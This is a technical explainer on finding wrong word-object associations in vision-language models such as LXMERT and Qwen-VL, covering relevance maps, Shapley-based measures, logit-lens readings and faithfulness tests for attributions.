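# Finding and correcting wrong word-object associations in vision-language transformers

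## How LXMERT answers questions about images

Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image. A vision-language transformer is a neural network that does this by processing the image and the question together through attention layers, which let each part of the input use information from the others. Such a network can give a correct answer for a bad reason. Asked "Is there a knife?" about a photograph of a kitchen table, it may answer "yes" because it has linked the word "knife" to an orange. A model's link between a word and part of an image is called a word-object association, and a wrong one can go unnoticed as long as the answers are right.

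Researchers developed many of the methods for finding and correcting wrong word-object associations on the model that Tan and Bansal (2019) presented in *LXMERT*. The model beat the best results then published on two question-answering benchmarks, and pretraining it took only ten days on four graphics cards. It is also simple enough to follow from input to answer.

### From photograph to answer

A separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, proposes boxes around things in the picture, and LXMERT receives 36 of these regions instead of the pixels. For each region, the detector supplies a vector of 2,048 numbers describing its appearance, together with the coordinates of its box. LXMERT projects the two to a common length, normalises them and averages them, so that one vector encodes both appearance and position. Tan and Bansal froze the detector, so training LXMERT never improves it. If no box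 covers the knife in the kitchen photograph, the later layers have little chance of recovering it.

LXMERT also turns the question into vectors. A tokenizer splits it into words or pieces of words, and the model gives each one a vector and adds a second vector for its position in the sentence. Before the first word, the model inserts an extra token named CLS (for "classification") that doesn't represent any word. Training turns this token's vector into a summary that the model uses to predict the answer.

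What happens next is mostly attention. An attention layer compares one vector, the query, with a set of context vectors y₁, y₂ and so on, and computes a matching score aⱼ for each. It converts the scores into weights,

αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ),

and outputs the weighted sum Σⱼ αⱼyⱼ. The weights are positive and add up to one, so a context vector with a weight near one dominates the result. In self-attention the query belongs to the same set as the context: words query words, or regions query regions. In cross-attention a word queries the regions, or a region queries the words. Each layer runs several of these computations side by side, and each of them is a "head" with its own weights.

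LXMERT has nine layers that process only the words and five that process only the regions. In these layers, the vector for "knife" can take in information from the preceding words "is there a", and the vector for an orange can take in information from the cutting board next to it. Next come five cross-modality layers, in which every word attends to all 36 regions and every region attends to all the words. The words then attend to one another, the regions do the same, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a small classifier uses the CLS vector to score every entry in a fixed list of answers, and the entry with the highest score becomes the answer. In pretraining, the list had 9,500 entries, including "yes".

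Information from the picture can reach the CLS vector by two routes. CLS can query the regions itself, or it can query words that have already queried the regions, so the evidence for "yes" need not pass through the word "knife". There are also many possible paths. Nine layers for words, five for regions and four attention steps in each of the five cross-modality layers make 34 steps, each with several heads. *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) presents a visual tool for inspecting such models. Even its reduced version of LXMERT, with four heads per step, produced 136 separate tables of attention weights for a single question, none of which alone records which region "knife" stands for.

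### What the pretraining tasks reward

Tan and Bansal pretrained LXMERT on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs, drawn from 180,000 images, then fine-tuned it for particular benchmarks. Pretraining combined five tasks with equally weighted losses. A model can do well on each of these tasks without locating the object that a word names.

| Pretraining task | What the model must do | A way to succeed without locating the named object |
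|---|---|---|
| Masked language modelling | Predict words, each hidden with a probability of 15% | Guess "knife" from "fork" and "plate" in the same caption |
| Region-feature regression | Reconstruct the appearance vector of regions, each blanked with a probability of 15% | Infer it from neighbouring regions |
| Detected-label classification | Predict the detector's category for a blanked region | Infer it from neighbouring regions or from the general topic of the sentence |
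| Cross-modality matching | Decide whether the sentence belongs to the image, when half the sentences come from elsewhere | Match kitchen words to a kitchen scene |
| Image question answering | Answer the question, where the sentence is one (about a third are) | Give the usual answer to that kind of question |

Detected-label classification comes closest to teaching the names of objects, because it pairs each region with one category. But the category is an entry in the detector's list, and no term in the loss connects that entry with the word "knife" in the sentence. The detector also produces the labels, so they include its errors. Tan and Bansal used them because the human labels in their source datasets did not follow a single scheme.

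LXMERT therefore learns word-object associations as a by-product of its training tasks. A model that has linked "carrot" to the orange-coloured region will fill in a hidden "carrot" more reliably than one that relies on the sentence alone, so training encourages the link. An experiment by Tan and Bansal gives good evidence that the tasks build some connection of this kind. When they removed both tasks in which image regions are blanked out, accuracy on NLVR2, a test of whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, fell from 74.9% to 50.9%, about what guessing would achieve.

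Another experiment in the LXMERT paper shows that training only weakly pushes the model to use the image. In this experiment, LXMERT started from the weights of BERT, a language model trained on text alone. Its training loss was lower than with random starting weights for the first three passes through the data, but the finished model was worse, scoring 70.1% on NLVR2 against 74.9%. The paper suggests that BERT could already guess hidden words well from the surrounding text, so it had less to gain from the image. If so, any regularity in the language that makes hidden words easier to guess also reduces how much the model gains from using the image during training.

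Their attention maps are consistent with this. For singular nouns, much of the attention between text and image went to the article before the noun, for example to "a" rather than "knife". LXMERT has no pretraining task that directly captures pairwise relationships between images and sentences, but Tan and Bansal ended the paper by saying that they were looking into such tasks.

### A correct "yes" that rests on fruit

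Suppose LXMERT answers "yes" to the question about the kitchen photograph and someone wants to know why. An attribution gives each region or word a score for how much it contributed to the answer. (For models that work on pixels, it is usually a heatmap with one score per pixel.) Suppose the attribution gives an orange a high score and the knife a score near zero.

If the scores are accurate, the answer lacks grounding, meaning that it does not rely on the image regions the question is about. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) treats grounding as a requirement of the task by definition, since the task is to answer questions about what an image contains. Accuracy does not measure grounding, so the correct "yes" would count in full towards the model's benchmark score.

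Such a link could form if knives and cut fruit often appear together in the training photographs, because a head that connects the word "knife" to the fruit would then usually provide a correct hint. Jaunet and colleagues found a head like this in their reduced LXMERT, in a photograph where the detector had missed the knife. They asked whether the knife was in the top part of the photo, and the model wrongly answered "yes". If they had asked only whether there was a knife, "yes" would have been correct, and the answer would not have revealed the faulty link.

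A rule such as "fruit on a table means yes" is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. The fruit rule will fail on an image that shows a bowl of apples but no knife.

A cruder shortcut is to ignore the picture and answer from the question alone. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) examined the original VQA dataset, a large collection of questions that people wrote about photographs. They found that "yes" was the answer to 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock". The people writing the questions could see the photograph, and few of them asked about a clock that was not there. "Yes" was also correct for 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a". On the later, more balanced version of the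 dataset, a text-only model still answered 66.8% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 88.2% for LXMERT.

*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) splits grounding into two conditions: the image has to affect the answer, and the effect has to come from the relevant part of the image. Blanking out the whole photograph exposes a model that answers from the question alone. But a model that wrongly relies on the fruit may well pass this check, because blanking out the photograph also removes the fruit, which can change the answer.

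*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For image regions, an attribution is plausible if it agrees with what a person would point to. In the kitchen example, a map that highlights the orange is faithful but implausible. A map that highlights the knife would look much better, but it would misrepresent how the model reached its answer and hide the fault from anyone checking the model. For this reason, the same paper suggests that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case.

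### The baseline model and the datasets

Grounding studies often compare LXMERT with UpDn, an older model that Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* and that won the 2017 VQA Challenge. LXMERT's detector comes from UpDn. UpDn compresses the whole question into one vector, uses that vector to give each region a single weight, adds up the weighted regions and classifies the result. Its attention is easy to read because there is only one set of weights, but those weights link the regions to the question as a whole and not to individual words such as "knife".

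Two datasets that recur in this research discourage shortcuts by changing which answers are common. Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by finding, for most questions in the original VQA data, a similar image with a different answer, which gave about 1.1 million image-question pairs. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built VQA-CP ("changing priors") by redistributing the VQA questions so that the typical answers differ between training and test. For example, the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in one training set and "skiing" in the matching test set. Every existing model they tried scored much lower on the rearranged data. The winner of the 2016 challenge fell from 59.7% on VQA v2 to 36.3% on its rearranged version. Models can still partly pass out-of-distribution tests like VQA-CP without grounding their answers in the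 image.

Other datasets come with evidence annotations, records of which regions matter for a question:

- GQA, by Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, has 113,000 photographs with scene graphs, which list the objects in each image with their boxes, attributes and relations. Software generated 22 million questions from the graphs (1.7 million in the balanced version), so each question carries pointers to the regions it mentions.
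- VQA-HAT, by Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, records human attention. People received a blurred photograph and sharpened the parts needed to answer the question. The dataset covers 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.
- CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, consists of computer-rendered geometric shapes, with an exact pixel mask of the relevant objects for each of about 140,000 questions.

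GQA's annotations mark what the question refers to, whereas VQA-HAT's mark what people chose to uncover. These choices vary between people. Das and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.62 between different people's maps for the same question. The masks in CLEVR-XAI are exact, but its scenes contain no knives, fruit or clutter.

### Models that write their answers

Unlike LXMERT, current generative models have no object detector and no fixed list of answers. They cut the image into small squares called patches, and a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors. Another component then converts these vectors into visual tokens by mapping them into the space in which a language model represents words. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this mapping with a single trainable matrix. Qwen2.5-VL, described in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025),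 uses patches 14 pixels wide and merges each block of four into one visual token. A photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels therefore becomes 1,200 tokens, where LXMERT would have 36 regions. A knife in the photograph may cover a dozen of these tokens, none of which has a bounding box. The language model takes the visual tokens and the question as input and writes its answer word by word, with each word depending on the image, the question and the words already written.

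LXMERT is now a historical model, and the generative design has also changed. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL also feeds visual tokens from several layers of the vision encoder directly into the corresponding layers of the language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3-VL's successor, Qwen3.5, as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video.

Researchers still test for LXMERT's weakness because the usual training objective for newer models has a similar gap. It rewards the model for predicting the next word of the answer, but Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, observe that nothing in it encourages a visual token to keep representing its own patch of the image. Qwen2.5-VL does have an advantage over LXMERT, whose pretraining tasks offered nothing comparable to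 its training data, which link particular phrases to boxes and points across more than 10,000 object categories. But Qwen2.5-VL writes those coordinates as text, so Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue that it can give the correct box for a cat with no internal link between the word "cat" and the visual tokens that show the cat. When they mapped how strongly each visual token in Qwen2.5-VL was associated with a given word, the maps only partly covered the named object.

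## Tracing an answer back to image regions and words

To find out whether LXMERT's "yes" rested on the knife or the orange, we have to combine its 34 attention steps into a single set of scores. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents a method that does this for any transformer and tests it on LXMERT, among other models. The resulting attribution, called a relevance map, combines attention and gradients across all layers. Each map takes one run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients as it does in training.

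### Building the relevance map

The method keeps four tables of running totals. Rᵗᵗ records how much information each text token (including CLS) has received from every text token, and Rⁱⁱ does the same for image regions. Rᵗⁱ records how much the text tokens have received from the regions, and Rⁱᵗ records the reverse. Before the first layer, each token contains only its own information, so Rᵗᵗ and Rⁱⁱ start as identity matrices and the other two tables start as zeros.

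At each attention step, the method needs to know which links helped to produce the answer. An attention weight shows how much one token took from another, but not whether this made "yes" more likely. Chefer and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the score for "yes" would rise if the weight grew. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

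Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺, with ∇A = ∂y/∂A.

Here A holds the attention weights of one head, y is the score of the answer, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose CLS gives the knife region a weight of 0.6 in one head, where the gradient is −0.5, and a weight of 0.2 in another, where the gradient is 1. The products are −0.3 and 0.2. Setting the negative product to zero gives an average of 0.1. Without that step, the average would be −0.05, which would hide that the second head used the knife in favour of "yes". The drawback is that the map shows only support for an answer. Finding the support for "no" requires a second map, with the score for "no" as y.

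When the words attend to one another, two tables change:

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā Rᵗᵗ
Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + Ā Rᵗⁱ

The old totals stay in the sum because a transformer layer adds its output to its input. The products account for mixing in earlier layers. If "knife" already contains information from "sharp", CLS also receives a little of that information when it attends to "knife". The second rule does the same for any image information already in the words. Self-attention among the regions follows the same two rules with t and i exchanged.

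Cross-attention needs some preparation. Multiplying by gradients usually makes the entries of Ā small, so the ones on the diagonal of Rᵗᵗ can outweigh everything a word has taken in from its neighbours. To correct this, the method subtracts the identity matrix from Rᵗᵗ, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity matrix back. In the result, Nᵗᵗ, a token's own content counts for one and its context also counts for one. Nⁱⁱ is the equivalent for regions. When the words query the regions, the updates are:

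Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (Nᵗᵗ)ᵀ Ā Nⁱⁱ
Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā Rⁱᵗ

By this point, both the words and the regions are mixtures. Ā links these mixtures, and the matrices on either side of it trace them back to the original words and regions. The first of these matrices is transposed, meaning its rows and columns are swapped. The second rule covers information from the text that returns to the text through the image. For example, if the orange's region contains information from the word "there", a token that queries that region receives some of that information. When the regions query the words, t and i are again swapped.

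Chefer and colleagues tested how much each part of their method matters on DETR, a transformer-based object detector, by using the relevance maps as outlines of the detected objects. The full method reached an average precision of 13.1, where a higher score means the outlines match the objects better. The score was 11.7 without the normalisation and 11.5 without the two N matrices. It fell to 0.1 when they kept only the newest product at each step instead of the running total. On LXMERT, the normalisation and the N matrices made little difference. The paper's explanation is that LXMERT has only 36 regions, already filtered for overlap, so the top region usually stays the same.

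### A worked case with two regions

Take a question reduced to CLS and "knife", and a photograph reduced to two regions. Region 1 shows the knife and region 2 the orange. In the first self-attention layer, CLS drew equally on itself and on "knife", while "knife" and the two regions drew only on themselves. After normalisation this gives

Nᵗᵗ = [[1.5, 0.5], [0, 2]] and Nⁱⁱ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]],

with the CLS row first. Then the text queries the regions, and the gradient-weighted map is

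Ā = [[0.1, 0.3], [0.4, 0]].

Multiplying the transposed text matrix by Ā gives [[0.15, 0.45], [0.85, 0.15]], and the image matrix doubles every entry. Since Rᵗⁱ started at zero, it now contains:

| | Region 1 (knife) | Region 2 (orange) |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "knife" | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The word "knife" gets 0.3 for the orange even though the corresponding entry in Ā is zero. CLS already contained some information from "knife" when it queried the orange, and the transposed matrix accounts for the word's contribution to that query (0.5 × 0.3 × 2).

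The two rows are easy to confuse. If the classifier read CLS at this point, the CLS row would show what the "yes" was based on, which is mainly the orange. The "knife" row shows which object the word is tied to, and that is the knife, by a wide margin. Someone who laid only the "knife" row over the photograph would see a bright knife and wrongly conclude that the answer was well grounded. The fault in this model is in what CLS collects, so it would not be fixed by training that strengthens the word-object association, which is already right.

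A later layer can still change the result, so only the CLS row after the last layer describes the answer. Suppose that in the next self-attention step CLS draws only on "knife", with a gradient-weighted value of 0.5. Its row becomes [0.3 + 0.5 × 1.7, 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3], or [1.15, 1.05], and the knife is now slightly ahead.

The "knife" row can also miss learned associations that the model didn't use for this answer. The gradients are computed for one particular answer, so a link that had no effect on "yes" scores near zero, however firmly the model has learned it. Such maps can still help explain errors. Rajabi and Košecká (2023), in *Towards Grounded Visual Spatial Reasoning in Multi-Modal Vision Language Models*, applied them to LXMERT on sentences such as "The bed is next to the bicycle" and concluded that its trouble with spatial relations came partly from failing to locate the nouns.

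### Other ways to score regions

Several older methods score the same regions. The table compares them for one LXMERT question with 36 regions.

| Method | What it computes | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Weights in the last attention layer | One run | Earlier layers, and whether a link helped or hurt the answer |
| Attention rollout | Product of the weights across layers | One run | Whether a link helped or hurt the answer |
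| Grad-CAM on attention | Last layer's weights, scaled by their gradients | One run, one backward pass | Earlier layers |
| Input gradients | Effect of a tiny change in a region's vector | One run, one backward pass | Effects of large changes, such as losing the whole region |
| Relevance map | Gradient-weighted attention, accumulated over all layers | One run, one backward pass | Evidence against the answer |
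| Leaving out one region | Drop in the answer's score when a region disappears | 37 runs | Regions that can stand in for each other |
| Shapley values | Average effect of a region over all combinations of the others | About 69 billion runs, or a sample of them | The route that the information took |

Rollout has a further problem with LXMERT because it was designed only for self-attention. To include it in their comparison, Chefer and colleagues had to combine it with the last cross-attention map. On the DETR outlines, relevance maps scored 13.1, raw attention 5.6, Grad-CAM 2.3 and rollout 0.1. These scores measure plausibility, since a map scores higher when it matches the shape of an object. The relevance map also did best in tests that removed the top-scoring regions from LXMERT's input.

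The ranking of the older methods depends on how they are applied. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared some of them on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small generative model. Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped with the named objects by 21.2%, compared with 8.2% for attention and 5.7% for rollout. This study applied Grad-CAM to the visual tokens' final vectors, whereas Chefer and colleagues had applied it to attention weights. Two papers that report "Grad-CAM" results may therefore have used different calculations.

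Input gradients can estimate how much the score would drop if a region's vector were set to zero. The estimate is the dot product of the region's gradient and its vector, and a single backward pass is enough to compute it for all 36 regions. It assumes that the score changes linearly as the vector shrinks to zero. When the model is almost certain of "yes", a small change to any region barely moves the probability, so every region can look unimportant.

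Leaving regions out avoids this assumption, but it fails when two regions contain the same evidence. Suppose two overlapping boxes both show the knife. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with either box or both, and 0.5 with neither. Removing either box alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both get a score of zero, even though removing both lowers it to 0.5.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem by testing each input in every possible company:

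φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that do not contain input j, and v(S) is the answer's score when the model receives only the inputs in S. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs could be added. In the example, a box adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each box averages 0.2. The two values add up to the total effect, as Shapley values always do.

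### How much of the credit goes to the image

Because Shapley values add up, they can also divide the credit between the photograph and the question. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, add up the absolute values for all text tokens (Φ_T) and for all image patches (Φ_I) and report the text's share:

T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I).

The image's share is what remains after subtracting the text's share. Earlier studies compared a model's accuracy with and without the image, but this can miss the image's influence when the model makes mistakes. If the answer is wrong in both cases, the difference in accuracy is zero, even if the model relied heavily on the photograph and misinterpreted it. MM-SHAP depends only on the model's output, so it works for both right and wrong answers.

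For LXMERT, the text's share was 51.5% on VQA and 57.8% on GQA. When the model judged whether a caption belonged to a photograph, the share was 35.5% for matching captions and 62.8% for mismatched ones. The balance depends on the task and the kind of example, so a single figure for how much LXMERT relies on the image would mean little. The share also varied between individual examples, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

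The exact calculation would take too long, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 combinations for p tokens, about 81 runs for a typical caption. They hide words behind a mask token and black out squares of the photograph, usually 16 of them. LXMERT took 15 seconds per image-caption pair on an older graphics card because its object detector has to process every altered photograph again. ALBEF, which has no detector, took two seconds.

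An even split between image and text contributions does not prove grounding, because MM-SHAP credits the image whether the model relied on the orange or on the knife. Scores for individual patches are more informative. In one of the paper's examples, LXMERT correctly matched a caption to its photograph, but the patches that contributed most did not all make sense, and the model had not linked the word "phone" to the phone.

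Parcalabescu and Frank later applied the measure to generative models in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024). They found that text contributed more than the image in every task they examined. The image contributed more when the models wrote explanations than when they wrote answers. A model's explanation may therefore refer closely to the image even when its answer relied on the image much less.

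### Reading visual tokens as words

In generative models, there is a direct way to see which word a piece of the image is tied to. The last step of a language model multiplies a vector by an "unembedding" matrix, W_U, to get one raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Normally the model does this to choose the next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from the middle of the network. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used it on visual tokens. For visual token i and word w, their map contains

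mᵢ(w) = max over layers l of softmax(W_U hₗ(i))_w,

where hₗ(i) is the token's vector after layer l and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To draw the map for "knife", one computes this number for every visual token and puts it in the place of the token's patch.

Jiang and colleagues made these maps for LLaVA, which divides its image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches. They applied a threshold to the maps to outline objects, which LLaVA had not been trained to do. The outlines overlapped with the true ones by 54.3% on average, compared with 39.3% for outlines from LLaVA's raw attention. Words that the tokenizer splits, such as "hot dog", are harder to locate because the method takes the highest probability among the pieces, and a piece that also occurs in other words adds noise.

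A logit-lens map corresponds to the "knife" row of the worked case and has no equivalent of the CLS row. In LLaVA the image comes before the question, and each token can take in information only from earlier tokens, so the visual tokens contain nothing from the question. The map for "knife" is therefore the same for every question about the image, and it cannot show what a particular answer was based on.

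The logit lens may also fail to show what a visual token contains. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and used GPT-5 to judge whether the words matched the image. Averaged over models and layers, the logit lens gave a sensible reading for only 24% of visual tokens. It did worst in the early layers, whose vectors are least like those that W_U normally receives. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes a related failure in late layers, where image patches decoded to commas or words like "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component shared by the text tokens, the same patches decoded to "bench" and "refrigerator".

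The logit lens can misread visual tokens partly because W_U is trained to predict the next word. When Krojer and colleagues gave a model an image of written text, the logit lens returned "potato" for the patch containing the word "couch". Their method, LatentLens, compares a visual token with vectors that the language model produced for words in about three million captions, then returns the closest matches. It returned "couch" for that patch, and across all models it gave sensible matches for 68% of visual tokens.

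LatentLens has also produced false matches. On some models, a few caption vectors were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues reported that rescaling each dimension of the vectors removed these matches. On the three models with the biggest drops, including a large version of Qwen2.5-VL, 50–80% of tokens then became readable in every layer. The patchy maps that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki obtained from a smaller Qwen2.5-VL with the logit lens may therefore be partly an artifact of that method. Krojer and colleagues have not studied whether the content that LatentLens finds affects what the models write.

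### Tracing answers that a model writes

In principle, relevance maps also work for generative models. When visual tokens and words form a single sequence, the model uses only self-attention, so the rule R ← R + ĀR is enough. The relevance scores for an answer word are in the row of R for the position from which the model predicts that word. The difficulty is the size of the attention tables, which each hold 1.69 million weights per head in each layer for 1,200 visual tokens and 100 words. Li and colleagues also point out that the fast attention software these models normally use does not return the weights.

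Li and colleagues therefore start from the final vectors of the visual tokens. Their Token Activation Map (TAM) first scores each visual token for the word in question, much like a logit lens on the last layer. TAM then corrects for the influence of earlier words. For example, when Qwen2-VL-2B had already mentioned a plate, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. TAM averages the maps of all earlier words, weighted toward those most closely associated with "fork". It scales this average to fit the "fork" map as well as possible and subtracts it. A filter then removes isolated bright spots. Together these steps raised the overlap with the named objects from 21.2% to 27.4%. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) builds on the same kind of per-token score.

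This correction is risky when the goal is to find shortcuts. If the model produced "fork" because of a plate in the image, the attribution should show the plate, but TAM may subtract it. Li and colleagues say that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. Their maps are useful for locating an object that a model has named, but a clean outline of the fork is weak evidence that the model relied on the fork to produce the word.

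Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, avoid the model's internals altogether. Their method, EAGLE, cuts the image into small pieces of similar colour and searches for a set of pieces S with a high value of

F(S) = Σ p(word | S) + Σ [1 − p(word | all pieces except S)],

where both sums run over the words to explain. The first sum is high if the pieces in S are enough to produce the words, and the second if the model can't produce them without S. The search adds one piece at a time, always choosing the one that raises F the most. Ranking 50 pieces this way takes 1,275 evaluations. For captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE needed 436 seconds per image, against 63 seconds for iGOS++, a method based on gradients. But it used 18 gigabytes of graphics memory where iGOS++ used 97, so it can run on much cheaper hardware.

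EAGLE also estimates whether a word depended on the image. It adds pieces of the image in order of importance and records how far the word's probability rises above its lowest point. This is more reliable than comparing the word's probability with the full image and with no image, because the probability can rise as pieces are added and then fall back to near where it started.

Tracing is harder when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because visual evidence may influence the answer through a word in the reasoning. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give an example in which the relevant evidence was an officer's cap. A method that traced only direct links from image to answer ranked the cap 164th among 176 patches. Following the single strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to second.

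Their method, VTRACE, first builds a table W of direct contributions from every token to every later one. It scales the table so that the largest entry is about one, which gives Ŵ, and then adds up paths of every length:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I.

The factor γ sets how much long paths count. Suppose a patch showing the knife contributes 0.05 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the word "blade" in the reasoning, and "blade" contributes 0.6 to the answer. With γ = 1, the patch gets 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35, seven times its direct contribution. The sum is quick to compute because it has an exact formula. In the paper's measurements, tracing all the words of a response took a median of 0.26 seconds.

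VTRACE also adjusts the balance between image and text. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly counted two dogs, yet two earlier methods ranked no image patch among the top ten tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking. VTRACE hides the image, the text and then both, and measures how much less likely the response becomes each time. From these drops it calculates a Shapley value for each side and rescales the image scores to match. After this rescaling, seven of the top ten tokens were image patches. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the patches, so it can't help decide between the knife and the orange.

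For yes/no questions, VTRACE also can't show whether the orange favoured "yes" or "no", only that it contributed to the answer. This is because the table W measures how much each token contributed to the vectors at later positions and contains no gradient of the answer's score. A relevance map can show which answer the orange favoured.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how the model works and on whether the question concerns an answer or a word. If the only question is how much the image counted overall, MM-SHAP is the right tool for any model small enough to run dozens of times per example. Otherwise, these are reasonable defaults:

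| Model | To find what an answer rested on | To find what a word is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | Leave out regions, singly and in pairs, since each run is cheap | Not possible from its attention, which has no weights for single words |
| LXMERT and other models with cross-attention | CLS row of the relevance map | The word's row of the same map |
| Generative model with a short answer | Relevance map for the answer's position, or EAGLE if memory is short | Logit lens on late layers, or LatentLens if the readings make no sense |
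| Generative model that reasons in writing | VTRACE, with a relevance map or EAGLE to check which answer the evidence favoured | The same two lenses |
| Model that gives access only to its output probabilities | EAGLE, or leaving out parts of the image | Not possible directly |

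## Testing whether the attribution can be trusted

Suppose the relevance map for the answer "yes" ranks the orange highest. The model may have relied on the orange, or the map may be wrong. The map can't be checked directly because there is no record of what the model used, so most tests change the input and see whether the answer changes as the attribution predicts.

### Removing regions in order of relevance

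Chefer and colleagues computed relevance maps for 10,000 randomly chosen questions from the VQA validation set. They then removed image regions step by step and measured LXMERT's accuracy at each step. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring regions are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are. The area under each accuracy curve summarises the result in one number.

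When the lowest-scoring regions were removed first, LXMERT kept most of its accuracy even after losing more than 80% of its regions, which left about seven of the 36. Removing the highest-scoring regions first made accuracy drop steeply. Accuracy never reached zero, even with no regions left, because the model could often guess the answer from the question alone. A model that ignored the photograph would keep its accuracy whichever regions were removed, so a flat curve in one order proves little without the other order for comparison.

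For generative models, Yuan and colleagues measured how probable the model's original response remained as they removed visual tokens (deletion) or restored them to an emptied image (insertion), starting with the highest-scoring tokens in both cases. A random ranking should give the same area under the probability curve for both, because removing a random half of the tokens is equivalent to restoring a random half. The gap between the two areas therefore measures how much better than chance a ranking is. On MMStar, a set of questions that depend on the image, VTRACE scored 0.600 for insertion and 0.352 for deletion with Qwen3-VL-8B. HETA, an older method, scored 0.497 and 0.463, barely better than chance.

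HETA looked much better when the ranking also included the words of the prompt. Its scores were then 0.489 and 0.245, a gap seven times as large as with the image alone. A method can therefore score well on image and text together even if its ranking of the image is almost useless, so only the test on the image alone is informative about grounding.

Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores, not their size. If a map gives twenty regions nearly equal scores, a little noise will change their order. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) attributes the mediocre insertion results of its own method to this problem, since the method spreads its scores widely over the words of a text. This explanation favors the paper's own method, but deletion tests do have this weakness.

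### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two scores condense the deletion test for a single question. Both start from the model's confidence in its original answer:

sufficiency = p(all regions) − p(top regions only)
comprehensiveness = p(all regions) − p(all regions except the top ones)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 on the full kitchen photograph, and the map ranks the orange and the cutting board highest. The probability is 0.75 with only those regions and 0.30 without them, so sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.50. A faithful attribution should have low sufficiency (which, confusingly, means that the regions suffice) and high comprehensiveness. This map therefore does well even though it highlights the wrong objects.

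The result depends on how many regions count as "top". In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) averaged the scores over the top 10%, 25% and 50%. They put an attribution in their best group for sufficiency if the model lost less than one percentage point of confidence, and in the best group for comprehensiveness if it lost at least 40 points. The kitchen map would be in the best group only for comprehensiveness.

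Reich and colleagues found two problems with using these scores separately. First, many questions with excellent sufficiency had poor comprehensiveness. A model that answers from the question alone produces this pattern. If its confidence is 0.80 whichever regions it is given, both scores are zero, which is excellent for sufficiency but poor for comprehensiveness. Second, the scores measure only changes in confidence in the original answer. If "knife" falls from 0.40 to 0.395 while "fork" rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the sufficiency score is nearly perfect even though the model now gives a different answer. Reich and colleagues' own test, FPVG, avoids both problems by checking whether the answer changes.

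### Different methods, different rankings

Attribution methods can rank objects very differently for the same model and questions. Reich and colleagues compared three methods on UpDn with questions from GQA. For a question with five relevant objects, for example, they counted how many were in the method's top five. For questions that FPVG classed as well grounded, the match was 60.9% for attention, 29.8% for leaving out one region at a time and 10.4% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's result was not far above the roughly 5% expected from random rankings, since the detector supplied about 91 objects per image and about five were relevant.

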